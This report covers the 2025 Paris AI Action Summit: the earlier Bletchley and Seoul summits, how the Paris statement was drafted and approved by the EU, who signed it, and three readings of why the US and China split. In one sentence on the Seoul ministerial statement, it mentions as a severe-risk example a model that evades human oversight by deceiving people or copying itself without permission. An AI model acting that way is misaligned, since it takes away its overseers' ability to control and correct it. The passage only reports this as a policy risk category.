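# The 2025 Paris AI Action Summit and Europe's attempt to bring the United States and China together on AI risk

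## The AI summits before Paris and why France wanted to host one

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, including heads of government, company executives, researchers and campaigners. It was the third summit in a series. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. China endorsed the Paris summit's closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

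Fifteen months earlier, at Bletchley, all three governments had signed the same declaration about the dangers of advanced AI. The split in Paris therefore raised the question of whether a European host can get Washington and Beijing to agree on what is dangerous about AI and what to do about it, or can only bring them to the same meeting.

### Declarations, convening and brokering

A summit declaration sets out aims that governments endorse together, but it is not legally binding. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treats such texts as soft law and argues that states keep control of them even when many companies, academics and campaigners take part in the summit. Only governments sign the final declarations of the AI summits. The host government leads the preparations, and much of the bargaining can be over before the delegates arrive.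 The Netherlands had prepared and negotiated the joint text before more than 2,000 delegates met in The Hague for a 2023 summit on military AI.

Convening means getting governments to attend the same meeting and work on the same text. Brokering is harder, because the host must move parties who disagree towards terms that both accept. The UK Government (2023) claimed the more modest role at Bletchley, announcing an agreement among leading AI nations "convened for the first time by the UK". Either role can end with a signed text, so outsiders can easily confuse the two unless they know what each side wanted beforehand and what it gave up.

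A broker between Washington and Beijing would try to get them to agree on which dangers of AI countries should address together, and how. Two governments can sign the same declaration without such an agreement if the wording is loose enough for each to read its own policy into it.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

A House of Lords committee proposed a London summit on the ethics of AI in 2018. The idea of a summit came back in May 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They discussed whether AI might threaten human existence and, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing the technology. Sunak announced one the following month.

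Inviting China was an awkward decision. The United States had been restricting China's access to the most advanced computing chips since October 2022, and hawks in Sunak's Conservative Party opposed an invitation. But his team judged that any agreement would mean far less without Chinese support. It was uncertain whether Beijing would accept, but it did, and sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology.

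*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, lists 28 countries and the European Union as signatories, including both the United States and China. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories singled out "frontier" AI, by which they chiefly meant general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. They wrote that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that systems might do something other than what people intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that "serious, even catastrophic, harm" was possible.

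Washington and Beijing thus shared wording on the dangers of AI but much less on how to address them. The signatories agreed to build "respective risk-based policies" and accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. It is also hard to find evidence that anyone brokered an agreement between the two countries. Ritchie and colleagues describe a dispute over the guest list, but no bargain between the American and Chinese delegations over the text.

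Britain's welcome to China had limits, too. On the second day, Sunak held a smaller meeting with leaders and AI companies about testing models for safety. The chair's statement from it, *Safety Testing* (2023), names ten countries and the European Union, but not China. China's science ministry announced the next day that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, but The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain had left China off its list of "like-minded" participants and that China was absent from the official handshakes and the family photograph.

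At Bletchley, Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The governments at the summit agreed to support a scientific assessment, at first called the "State of the Science" report, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped found modern AI. The British government told the UK Parliament that the report would help build a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. Its backers hoped that governments that distrust one another might still accept the same evidence. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the full version followed in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report.

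### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next meeting, which the organisers billed as a "mini" summit. They dropped "safety" from the title and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. Critics complained that this diluted the focus on safety, the one thing that had set Bletchley apart from many other AI meetings. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found some merit in that complaint. CSIS still considered the meeting a success, mostly because Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced their own safety institutes, and ten countries and the EU agreed to link such institutes in a network.

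The Seoul summit produced several texts, and later accounts often conflate them. Leaders met by video on 21 May and issued the Seoul Declaration, with the statement of intent on safety institutes as an annex. Its signatories were the ten countries and the European Union that had met on the second day of the Bletchley summit. Ministers met in person on 22 May, and 27 countries and the EU endorsed a separate Ministerial Statement. The Australian Government reprinted these texts under the title *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

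Sixteen companies also made voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish, before the French summit, frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu AI, the only Chinese firm. Other Chinese developers later adopted their own safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found the language of the two sets strikingly similar, so companies, at least, had some basis for a common framework. In January 2025, Carnegie hoped that more Chinese firms would sign the Seoul version in Paris.

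The ministers went further than the Bletchley summit had. They promised to work out the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", and aimed to have proposals ready before the summit in France. Their examples included a model that could give terrorists or other non-state actors meaningful help in making chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. France signed this, and so accepted a deadline tied to the summit it would host.

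China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, which was the leaders' text, but it had not been invited to the leaders' session. Asked why China was not invited, a South Korean official said the invitations had been discussed mainly among those who attended the previous year's summit at Bletchley, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. CSIS also reports that the hosts invited China only to the ministerial meeting. Ritchie and colleagues write that China "refrained from signing" the declaration, which suggests a refusal, but that is unlikely because China was not asked to sign it.

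China's absence from the Ministerial Statement is harder to explain. In its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK Government recorded that China took part in person and engaged in that day's discussions on AI safety, yet China is not on the list of signatories. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reports that China attended the meetings but did not join the agreements. Neither account gives a reason or establishes whether the hosts formally asked China to sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list, so absence alone is weak evidence of a quarrel.

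Beijing may have been put off by the practical measures that were new in the ministers' statement: outside evaluation of powerful models, shared test data and common thresholds. This is a guess, but letting others help decide when a model has become too dangerous is a bigger concession than acknowledging a danger. Language about values seems a less likely reason, because the ministers' statement does not include the leaders' call for AI that would "protect and promote democratic values", and China had already accepted language on human rights at Bletchley.

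The United States and China were also dealing with AI outside the summits. Earlier in May 2024, they held their first high-level talks on AI in Geneva, according to Michigan Public's *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024). Each also took its own AI resolution to the UN General Assembly, which adopted both without a vote. Natorski observes that the early sponsors of the American resolution were mostly developed countries and those of the Chinese resolution mostly developing ones, and that two rival "groups of friends" grew out of them, one led by the United States and Morocco, the other by China and Zambia. Any host seeking a common framework would have to start from this division.

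### What France wanted from a summit

France had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts without much liking the thinking behind them. The fullest account of its aims from before the Paris summit is *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment seven months earlier. Pouget argued that France had given lower priority to the risks of frontier models in order to promote its own vision of openness and innovation, and that this vision was at least partly a response to the United States and Britain making AI a security matter.

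France's motives came partly from its older foreign policy goals. President Emmanuel Macron, in the tradition of Charles de Gaulle, had long called for a world with more than two centres of power and for a European "third way", separate from the United States and China. In AI, that meant open-source software and shared digital resources, which French governments had favoured for a decade as a way for Europe to become independent of American technology companies.

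There was also suspicion about who gains from safety rules. An AI commission appointed by the French government reported in 2024, and its leadership included Anne Bouverot, who later organised the summit as Macron's special envoy. In Pouget's summary, the commission largely dismissed the gravest risks as hype and suggested that such warnings served to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI in the hands of the firms that already dominated it, most of them American. An executive order from President Joe Biden required American providers of computing power to tell the US government when foreigners used it to train powerful models. The commission saw this as an attempt to slow foreign competitors, ease economic espionage and reinforce American domination. Pouget notes that the commission seemed to give little weight to the reporting duties the United States had also placed on its own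 companies.

France had commercial reasons to think this way. Mistral, a Paris start-up that released many of its models openly, had recently been valued at $2 billion, and Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 ranked France third for producing notable models, behind the United States and China. In the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France had pushed so hard to weaken the rules on powerful models that, in Pouget's judgement, it nearly stopped the law from passing. He warned that France would need to convince other governments that its worry about concentrated power was sincere and not just a way to protect its own firms.

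The suspicion of American rules could still pass for an even-handed position. Many governments feared missing out on AI more than they feared the technology itself, and Pouget thought a middling AI power might represent them better than the United States could. He added that China and India had found France a more reliable and less judgemental partner than Washington or Brussels. In May 2024, Paris and Beijing issued a joint declaration on governing AI. These advantages helped France as a convener, but they could both help and hinder it as a broker, because a broker needs the trust of both sides and much of France's appeal to Beijing came from its distance from the American position. France had also chosen to play down misuse and loss of control, the risks on which the United States and China already had some limited common ground.

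Pouget did not think France could simply deny the risks of misuse and loss of control, because the AI Act, which binds France, covers them, and going back on earlier agreements would annoy allies. He advised France to widen the list of risks, as the French commission had begun to do by including the concentration of power over AI, the disruption of work, and the loss of languages and cultures.

Officials told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be only one of five topics on the summit's programme. France settled on AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, including Bengio's report, came under trust in AI.

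### January 2025

Sunak and Biden, the two leaders who had done most to put frontier risk on the agenda, were both out of office by the end of January 2025. Sunak lost the July 2024 British election to Keir Starmer, whose Labour Party had promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. Labour then held off from legislating, and Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing American investment may have been one reason. In January 2025 the new government introduced an AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, who had led the preparations for Bletchley. The plan focused on infrastructure, skills and growth.

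Donald Trump took office on 20 January, three weeks before the summit opened. France had planned the event, and framed its objections to American policy, while Biden was president. The new administration had barely any time to form a position on a text that other governments were already negotiating.

On the day of the inauguration, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, and let anyone download it. American chip controls, meant partly to keep Chinese developers from reaching the frontier of AI, had been in force for more than two years. In the weeks before the summit, several governments began to rally around "national champions" in AI, partly in response to R1. The model was good evidence for France's argument that a newcomer with an open model could challenge the American giants, but because the newcomer was Chinese, its success also gave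 Washington one more reason to see AI as a race against Beijing. The International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January, nine days after R1 and twelve days before the delegates gathered at the Grand Palais.

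## How the Paris statement was drafted, what it says and who signed it

Negotiators had settled nearly all the wording of the Paris statement eleven days before the summit opened. *Leaked*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, contains a full draft dated 30 January 2025. Its main text matches the final version, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), except that the draft has "XX" in place of the number of participating countries. The leaders who met at the Grand Palais do not seem to have changed the text before deciding whether to sign it.

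Most of the other evidence on the drafting comes from the EU. Its member governments had to approve the text before the European Commission, the EU's executive, could endorse it on the bloc's behalf, and this process produced a series of dated papers. The papers cover only the European side of the negotiation and do not record what American or Chinese officials asked for.

### The early drafts

France set out its plans in a note to EU ministers in November 2024 (Council of the European Union, *AI Action Summit*, 2024). Groups drawn from governments, companies, universities and civil society had been working on proposals since June. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, led the preparations with five thematic envoys and reported regularly to an international steering committee. France named three possible main results: a global platform to help countries build up their AI capacity, better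 information and standards on AI's environmental footprint, and a clearer and more inclusive system of global governance.

The plans for governance were the most ambitious of these and were cut back the most. On 13 December, Hersey (2024), in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*, reported for the news service MLex on a draft closing statement that sought international consensus on a system of AI governance. The draft also proposed a new global forum. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, would contribute, along with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, and the network of AI safety institutes agreed in Seoul.

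A working group was meanwhile looking for points of consensus. Its co-chairs were Abhishek Singh, of India's electronics and IT ministry, and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs. They write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met over seven months. The group mapped what AI governance has to cover, from technical standards and ethics guidelines to safety frameworks. It then reviewed what international and regional bodies were already doing, relying on those bodies' own declarations. The rapporteurs had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify these declarations, so they chose not to publish the review. They left it with the group's members, the organisations concerned and the officials carrying out the Global Digital Compact,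 a UN agreement on digital policy.

The group discussed how to make standards and policies compatible between countries but reached no conclusion. Singh and Verdier thought the world clearly needed a system for governing AI, but they admitted that the group had not properly debated the question. The hosts therefore had a weak basis for founding a new forum in February.

*Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that the drafters had scaled back their ambitions again, this time on human rights, job protection and the environment as well as on global governance. They now gave the UN a prominent place and the OECD a smaller one. In the published text, the signatories reaffirm their commitment to two bodies that UN members had already promised in the Global Digital Compact, but they create no new forum.

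The drafters also weakened the language on safety. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) compares the final statement with an early draft, in which governments committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In the final text they only "note" those commitments, which requires no action. Monitoring would have meant checking, for instance, whether the companies that made promises in Seoul had published their risk frameworks. The drafters also removed a mention of the work of the network of safety institutes.

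Both changes had happened by 30 January, since the leaked draft already has "note" and leaves out the network. Hersey does not attribute the softening to any government. The Trump administration, then ten days in office, may have been responsible, but the earlier draft could also have lost its stronger wording before the inauguration.

### How the EU approved the text

*Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note from the Council of the European Union to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, gives the timetable. On 19 November 2024, the Commission told the Council, where the member governments meet, that it intended to take part in the summit and endorse its statements. The statements would be a non-binding instrument, the EU's term for an international text it endorses without taking on legal obligations. On 2 December, at a session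 of employment and social affairs ministers, the Council authorised the Commission to negotiate.

The Commission then brought drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January, and governments could respond in the meetings and in writing. The last meeting looks hurried, since the Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2025) went out only three days ahead. It called an informal videoconference with the summit as the only substantive item, and the document was to follow. Austria sent written comments that same day, according to the Austrian Parliament's register entry, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

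On 4 February, the Commission submitted what the Council called the "final version", revised to reflect governments' feedback. The next day, the ambassadors agreed to use a written procedure, in which governments answer by email instead of voting at a meeting. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked for a yes or a no by noon on 6 February. Governments could still refuse or attach their own statements, but they could no longer propose amendments.

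The Council extended the voting deadline twice. Voting closed at 19:09 on 6 February, five days before the leaders' session, with all delegations in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Only Italy attached a statement. It said there was not yet enough detail about the public-interest AI platform announced in the text, and reserved the right to decide later whether to join.

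The 27 EU governments had a little over two days to approve the final wording, but they had seen earlier drafts over the previous three weeks, and the text was not binding. Approving it gave them a common position before the summit, so the EU had already decided its response when the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

### What changed in the last days

The day after the vote, the Council circulated the text again, as the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and mentioned only "a minor update in the title". This version can be set beside the leaked draft and the published statement:

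| | Leaked draft, 30 January | Council text, 7 February | Published text, 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | "XX countries" | "XX countries" | "over 100 countries" |
| Existing work on AI governance | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" | "We have worked towards a mapping" | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" |
| Earlier voluntary commitments | "we note" | "we note" | "we note" |
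| Limit to civil uses of AI | No footnote | Footnote | Footnote |
| Founders of the public-interest platform | Unnamed | Unnamed | Nine countries in a footnote |

In the Council's version, the signatories claim to have worked towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The draft of 30 January and the published statement instead have a vaguer sentence about taking note of discussions in international forums. If only the title changed between the Council's two versions, then the EU's governments approved a sentence that the summit never issued. The Council's papers give no reason for the difference. Singh and Verdier confirm that their working group produced a map and a review, and they explain why the review was not published, but they do not connect that decision with the wording of the statement.

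The difference is small in practice, since a government that approved the claim about mapping would hardly object to taking note of discussions. But it does show that the "final version" of 4 February was changed slightly afterwards, and that the Council's papers are an imperfect guide to what the leaders signed.

Transformer's copy of the draft has no footnote limiting the statement to civil uses, but that does not prove that someone added the limit after 30 January. The footnote may have been lost in copying, as happened with the version on the Canadian prime minister's website.

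The parts of the statement that did not change may matter more for judging France as a broker. Transformer reported in the week before the summit that American officials looked unlikely to sign. It pointed to the words "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability", and quoted Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, who thought signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interest. The three themes stayed in despite this public warning. The drafts are consistent with France refusing to give way, with the Americans never proposing other wording, or with the two sides talking and failing to agree. They rule out a late compromise on the text, since no sentence of the main statement moved towards the American position after 30 January.

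### The statement, paragraph by paragraph

The published statement has six numbered paragraphs. In the first, the signatories link the summit to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a French-led initiative on development finance. They base their actions on "science, solutions" and "policy standards". Under solutions, they specifically mention open AI models, "in compliance with countries frameworks", a phrase that leaves each government free to regulate them as it likes.

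The second paragraph is about inclusion. The signatories want AI that is based on human rights, centred on people, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. They also say it is urgent to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build their own AI capacities.

The third paragraph is the longest. It opens with a list of existing initiatives, including UN resolutions, UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, the African Union's AI strategy and the work of the OECD, the G7 and the G20. Six priorities follow:

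1. making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
2. ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
3. helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
4. encouraging uses of AI that are good for work, labour markets and sustainable growth;
5. making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
6. reinforcing international cooperation on governance.

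"Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second priority. The third includes a warning about market concentration, which the French AI commission had also complained about. A government could adopt nearly everything else on the list without changing its policies.

Three pieces of work are supposed to deliver on these priorities. The most concrete is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, meant to support shared digital resources and technical help with data, model development, computing power, auditing, training and funding. A footnote names nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. French officials had led people to expect something larger. On the summit's opening day, Hersey (2025) reported in *Is the all-action Paris AI summit more about France, Europe or the world?* that Ombeline Gras, an adviser to Macron, had described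 a government-led body in Paris that would start with 60 nations and invest in AI infrastructure.

According to the statement, "founding members have launched" the platform, so a country could endorse the statement without joining the platform. Italy had made sure this was possible. China and the EU as a bloc both endorsed the statement without being founding members. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* therefore overstates the commitment in saying that the signatories agreed to launch the platform.

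The signatories note that they discussed energy for the first time at one of these summits. They welcome an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and promise an international discussion on AI and the environment, but they set no target for energy use or emissions. The website eTrade for all observed that climate had been dropped from the statement and that even the environment had been narrowed to energy. It attributed this to the influence of France, which has a large nuclear industry. CSIS reports that Macron, in his speech, contrasted Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with France's nuclear-powered "plug, baby, plug".

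The signatories recognise a need to know more about how AI affects the labour market, and propose a network of observatories to study it. The statement sets no budget, date or lead organisation for the network. Governments with very different labour laws could still join, because they would only have to gather and share information.

The fourth paragraph covers governance. The signatories call for dialogue that includes companies and civil society as well as governments, and for a "global reflection" on safety, sustainable development, innovation, international law, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. They reaffirm a commitment to start two UN bodies from the Global Digital Compact, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This puts future scientific advice and discussion under the UN, where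 every country has a seat. The signatories also ask that existing efforts not duplicate each other. They do not mention the International AI Safety Report.

The fifth paragraph, on trust and safety, has three sentences and about 70 words. The signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. They promise to keep addressing the risks AI poses to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see, and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement. The paragraph does not follow up on the ministers' promise in Seoul to propose thresholds for severe risk in time for the French summit. Safety campaigners objected strongly to its lack of substance.

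The last paragraph lists upcoming meetings where the signatories can follow up their commitments: a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand, China's annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the UN's AI for Good summit. India is not among the hosts listed, although by the end of the Paris summit it was due to hold the next one in the series. Hersey had read the mention of Kigali in the drafts as a sign that Rwanda might be the next host. The leaders' plans had evidently changed after that part of the text was written.

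A footnote to the title restricts all six paragraphs of the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with the earlier summits. In November, France had still listed military uses among the subjects for more exploratory discussion in Paris, and Singh and Verdier name them among the issues that governance must deal with. The fourth paragraph refers to humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. But because of the footnote, no signatory accepted any commitment on military AI, and China and the United States could not have used the statement to limit each other's armed forces even if both had signed.

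### Who signed, and why the counts differ

The list that the French presidency released on 11 February has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57 countries. The other 15 entries include the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the European Commission and the African Union Commission, but also the French university Sciences Po, a European consumer organisation and one AI company, Hugging Face. This first version does not quite fit Natorski's rule that only governments sign the summits' final declarations.

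The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) later published the statement with a list of 58 different countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, but no companies or campaign groups. CNW (2025), a Canadian press-release service, carried it on 12 February. This version lists Estonia only once and includes Cambodia, which is missing from the French list. Cambodia may have signed late, or the French press office may have typed Estonia in its place by mistake.

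MLex (2025) also counted 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union, on the afternoon of 11 February. Other counts were higher:

- AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed its figure of 61 countries to the French presidency.
- CSIS also has 61, but as "countries and regional blocs", which is one more than the Canadian total of 60.
- HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 60 in one sentence and 64 in another.

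The reported totals differ partly because outlets counted different things as signatories. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* made a larger error by attributing the joint call to "around a hundred countries", which is roughly the number that attended. The best-supported figure is 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, because it comes from a complete list of names without duplicates.

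About 40 of the countries that took part therefore did not sign, and most of them attracted no attention. The United States and the United Kingdom attracted attention because of their importance in AI and because both had signed at Bletchley. Four other countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign in Paris: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. This may mean little, since Brazil and Ireland had not endorsed the ministers' text in Seoul but both signed in Paris.

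CSIS calls the Paris statement the most inclusive of the series, compared with 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 in Seoul. The Seoul figure covers only the leaders' declaration, since the ministers' text had 28. Much of the growth since Bletchley is European. All 27 EU members signed individually in Paris, but only six had at Bletchley, where the EU's own signature covered the rest. Outside the EU, the number of signatory countries rose from 22 to 31. Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa and Thailand were among those that had signed none of the earlier texts. The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Paris.

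### France, India and the EU

France hosted the summit, ran the preparations through Bouverot's team and published the resulting statement. It also had the most to gain from the summit. The day before it opened, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, and Matthieu Landon, one of his advisers, told reporters that the government expected the summit to show that "France and Europe are leading countries in this field".

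India took an active part as co-chair. Prime Minister Narendra Modi chaired the leaders' meeting with Macron, and Singh led the governance working group with Verdier. India was a founding member of the public-interest platform and, according to Hersey, had been helping to develop its software modules and databases. It is hard to tell which sentences of the statement came from India. The emphasis on developing countries and shared digital resources suited its policies, but France had been promoting open-source software for years and also wanted the support of poorer countries. India's involvement also made the invitation look less Western, which may have helped win over Beijing and many of the smaller signatories.

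The EU neither hosted nor chaired the Paris summit. Formally, it had the same role as at the previous summit, in Seoul, which South Korea and Britain hosted. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) shows the Commission seeking approval for the Seoul texts, also as a non-binding instrument. France's note of November 2024, prepared as "information from France" for ministers to hear under any other business on 6 December, also suggests that the EU did not lead the Paris summit. In it, France promised to build on the work of the UN, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the G20, and did not mention the EU.

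The organisers' publicity gave Europe more prominence. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Bouverot wrote that Paris, France and Europe would be at the centre of the world's attention. Hersey noted that the organisers, including Macron, spoke of an EU role in organising the event but emphasised France more. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, addressed the leaders directly after the American vice-president, JD Vance, who left without hearing her. She announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe.

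Europe convened the Paris summit only in a loose sense, since France sent the invitations and shared the chair with India. The EU's 27 member governments had agreed on the text beforehand and made up nearly half the countries on the list of signatories. This guaranteed France a minimum of support, but the bloc had no mandate to bargain with the United States or China on behalf of the whole summit. The Commission was authorized to negotiate and endorse the text for the EU.

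Some European governments were also less enthusiastic than France about the summit format. Some officials told CSIS that the Paris summit had produced so little that they were considering asking for an end to the summits. They preferred to concentrate on the Global Partnership on AI and on the UN bodies that the Paris signatories had just reaffirmed.

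## Three readings of the split between China and the United States

China signed the Paris statement and the United States did not, and commentators have drawn three conclusions about Europe from this. Optimists say the summit showed that Europe can convene the two leading AI powers, because both came and one signed. Sceptics say it showed that Europe cannot get both to endorse one text. Critics of the statement think the summit tested neither claim, because the text called for so little on AI risk that signing or refusing it meant little.

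The optimists and the sceptics could both be right, since it is easier to convene countries than to broker an agreement between them. But if the critics of the text are right, the other two groups are reading too much into the list of signatories. Several commentators hold more than one of these views. Few argue every step of a case, so each reading here combines premises from several people.

### Paris showed that Europe can convene

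Clara Chappaz, France's junior minister for AI, gave the government's view to the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 18 March 2025. She called the summit "an immense success" (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). She said France could be pleased with it diplomatically, even without the American and British signatures, because it had united international actors "around common values". She also listed practical results, such as Current AI, a foundation backed by governments and companies, with an initial €400 million for open AI models and other projects.

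The optimists' case runs as follows:

1. Both powers sent senior figures: Vice-President JD Vance for the United States and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing for China.
2. China signed the statement, having signed neither of the main government texts in Seoul.
3. The signatories formed the broadest coalition of any AI summit up to then.
4. The United States could have signed and chose not to, so its absence from the list reflects American policy and not a failure by the host.
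5. A European host can therefore bring both powers to a meeting and build a wide agreement there, even if one of them stays out of it.

Even some of the summit's critics accept the first premise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, was scathing about the summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, but he still wrote that France and Britain were "to be commended for bringing the US and China to discussions". At the end of the summit's first day, the French president promised to work with both the United States and China "whatever the geopolitics will be" (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*).

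Two delegations can attend the same summit without dealing with each other. Worldcrunch reports that Vance left the official dinner at the Élysée Palace just before Zhang was due to speak. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that Vance did hold separate talks with Macron and Ursula von der Leyen.

Hallam also writes that France and India "secured" China's support, to the surprise of some observers. The signature would be an achievement only if China had needed persuading. China may have been willing to sign from the start, since it had issued a joint declaration with France nine months earlier.

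The breadth of the coalition impressed people who follow the role of poorer countries in AI governance. In *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), published by the American think tank New America, visiting scholar Laura Kupe welcomed the signatures of South Africa, India, Brazil and Nigeria. Faisal Lalani, of the Global Center on AI Governance, was pleasantly surprised that more countries had not refused. This supports the optimists' reading, because a refusal by the leading AI power could have given others an excuse to withdraw. But the EU's governments had already approved the text by then, so the signatories outside the EU are better evidence that the coalition held.

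The fourth premise is true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Every government that doesn't sign has chosen not to, and a broker's job is to change such choices. Laetitia Saint-Paul, the deputy who chaired Chappaz's hearing, welcomed the 60 or so signatures but told the minister that the American and British refusals had somewhat weakened the result. She asked whether the reluctant countries could still be won over. Chappaz replied that Britain had taken a large part in the preparations and that France hoped to win it over, but she expressed no such hope about the United States.

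The longest argument that Paris succeeded is an article on eTrade for all, which CADE's *Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good* attributes to Jovan Kurbalija. He calls the summit "not a failure of diplomacy but a triumph of clarity and purpose", but the triumph he describes is that governments turned from speculative long-term dangers to jobs, innovation and the public good. He thinks the organisers deliberately lowered their ambitions, even calling the text a "statement" rather than a "declaration". According to eTrade for all, he also concedes that the text gave AI safety "a very weak recognition". He approves of this, but those who think Paris tested nothing use it as their main premise.

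### Paris showed that Europe cannot bring both powers into one text

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde directs the technology centre at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri). In an Ifri paper (2025) the month before the summit, she called it an unprecedented opportunity to agree on a vision for governing AI. Afterwards, she told Coffey in an interview for the French broadcaster RFI that the two missing signatures were "a slap in the face for French diplomacy" (*AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures*).

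She added that the Élysée had wanted an alliance of democracies behind a text on human rights. The result was almost the reverse, since China signed and two of the most important democracies did not. By her account, China's signature, which optimists count as their best evidence, was not the one France most wanted.

Sceptics argue in roughly these steps:

1. A common frame on AI risk has to include the United States, because most of the leading developers are American.
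2. France and the EU have no developer to match the American leaders and do not make the most advanced AI chips, so they have little that Washington needs.
3. Washington will therefore cooperate only on its own terms.
4. France also presents itself as a rival to both powers, which makes it a poor go-between.
5. A European host can therefore collect signatures, but it cannot get the two powers to agree.

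Ó hÉigeartaigh supports the first premise, although he also praised France for getting both powers to attend. He wrote that "any international cooperation realistically needs US buy-in". If he is right, a coalition of almost any size would be inadequate without the United States.

The premise that Europe is weak needs some qualification. Alain David, a Socialist deputy, told Chappaz's hearing that, according to a Stanford University study, the United States had developed 61 of the leading AI models, Europe 21 and China 15. By that count Europe was ahead of China, and nobody suggests leaving China out of a common framework. But the number of models is a poor guide to how capable they are or who controls the hardware. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, the technology policy specialist Pablo Chavez noted that a rule left over from the Biden administration would limit exports of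 advanced AI chips to most countries. The consultancy DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025) points out that American chip firms depend on others too, because Taiwan manufactures most AI chips.

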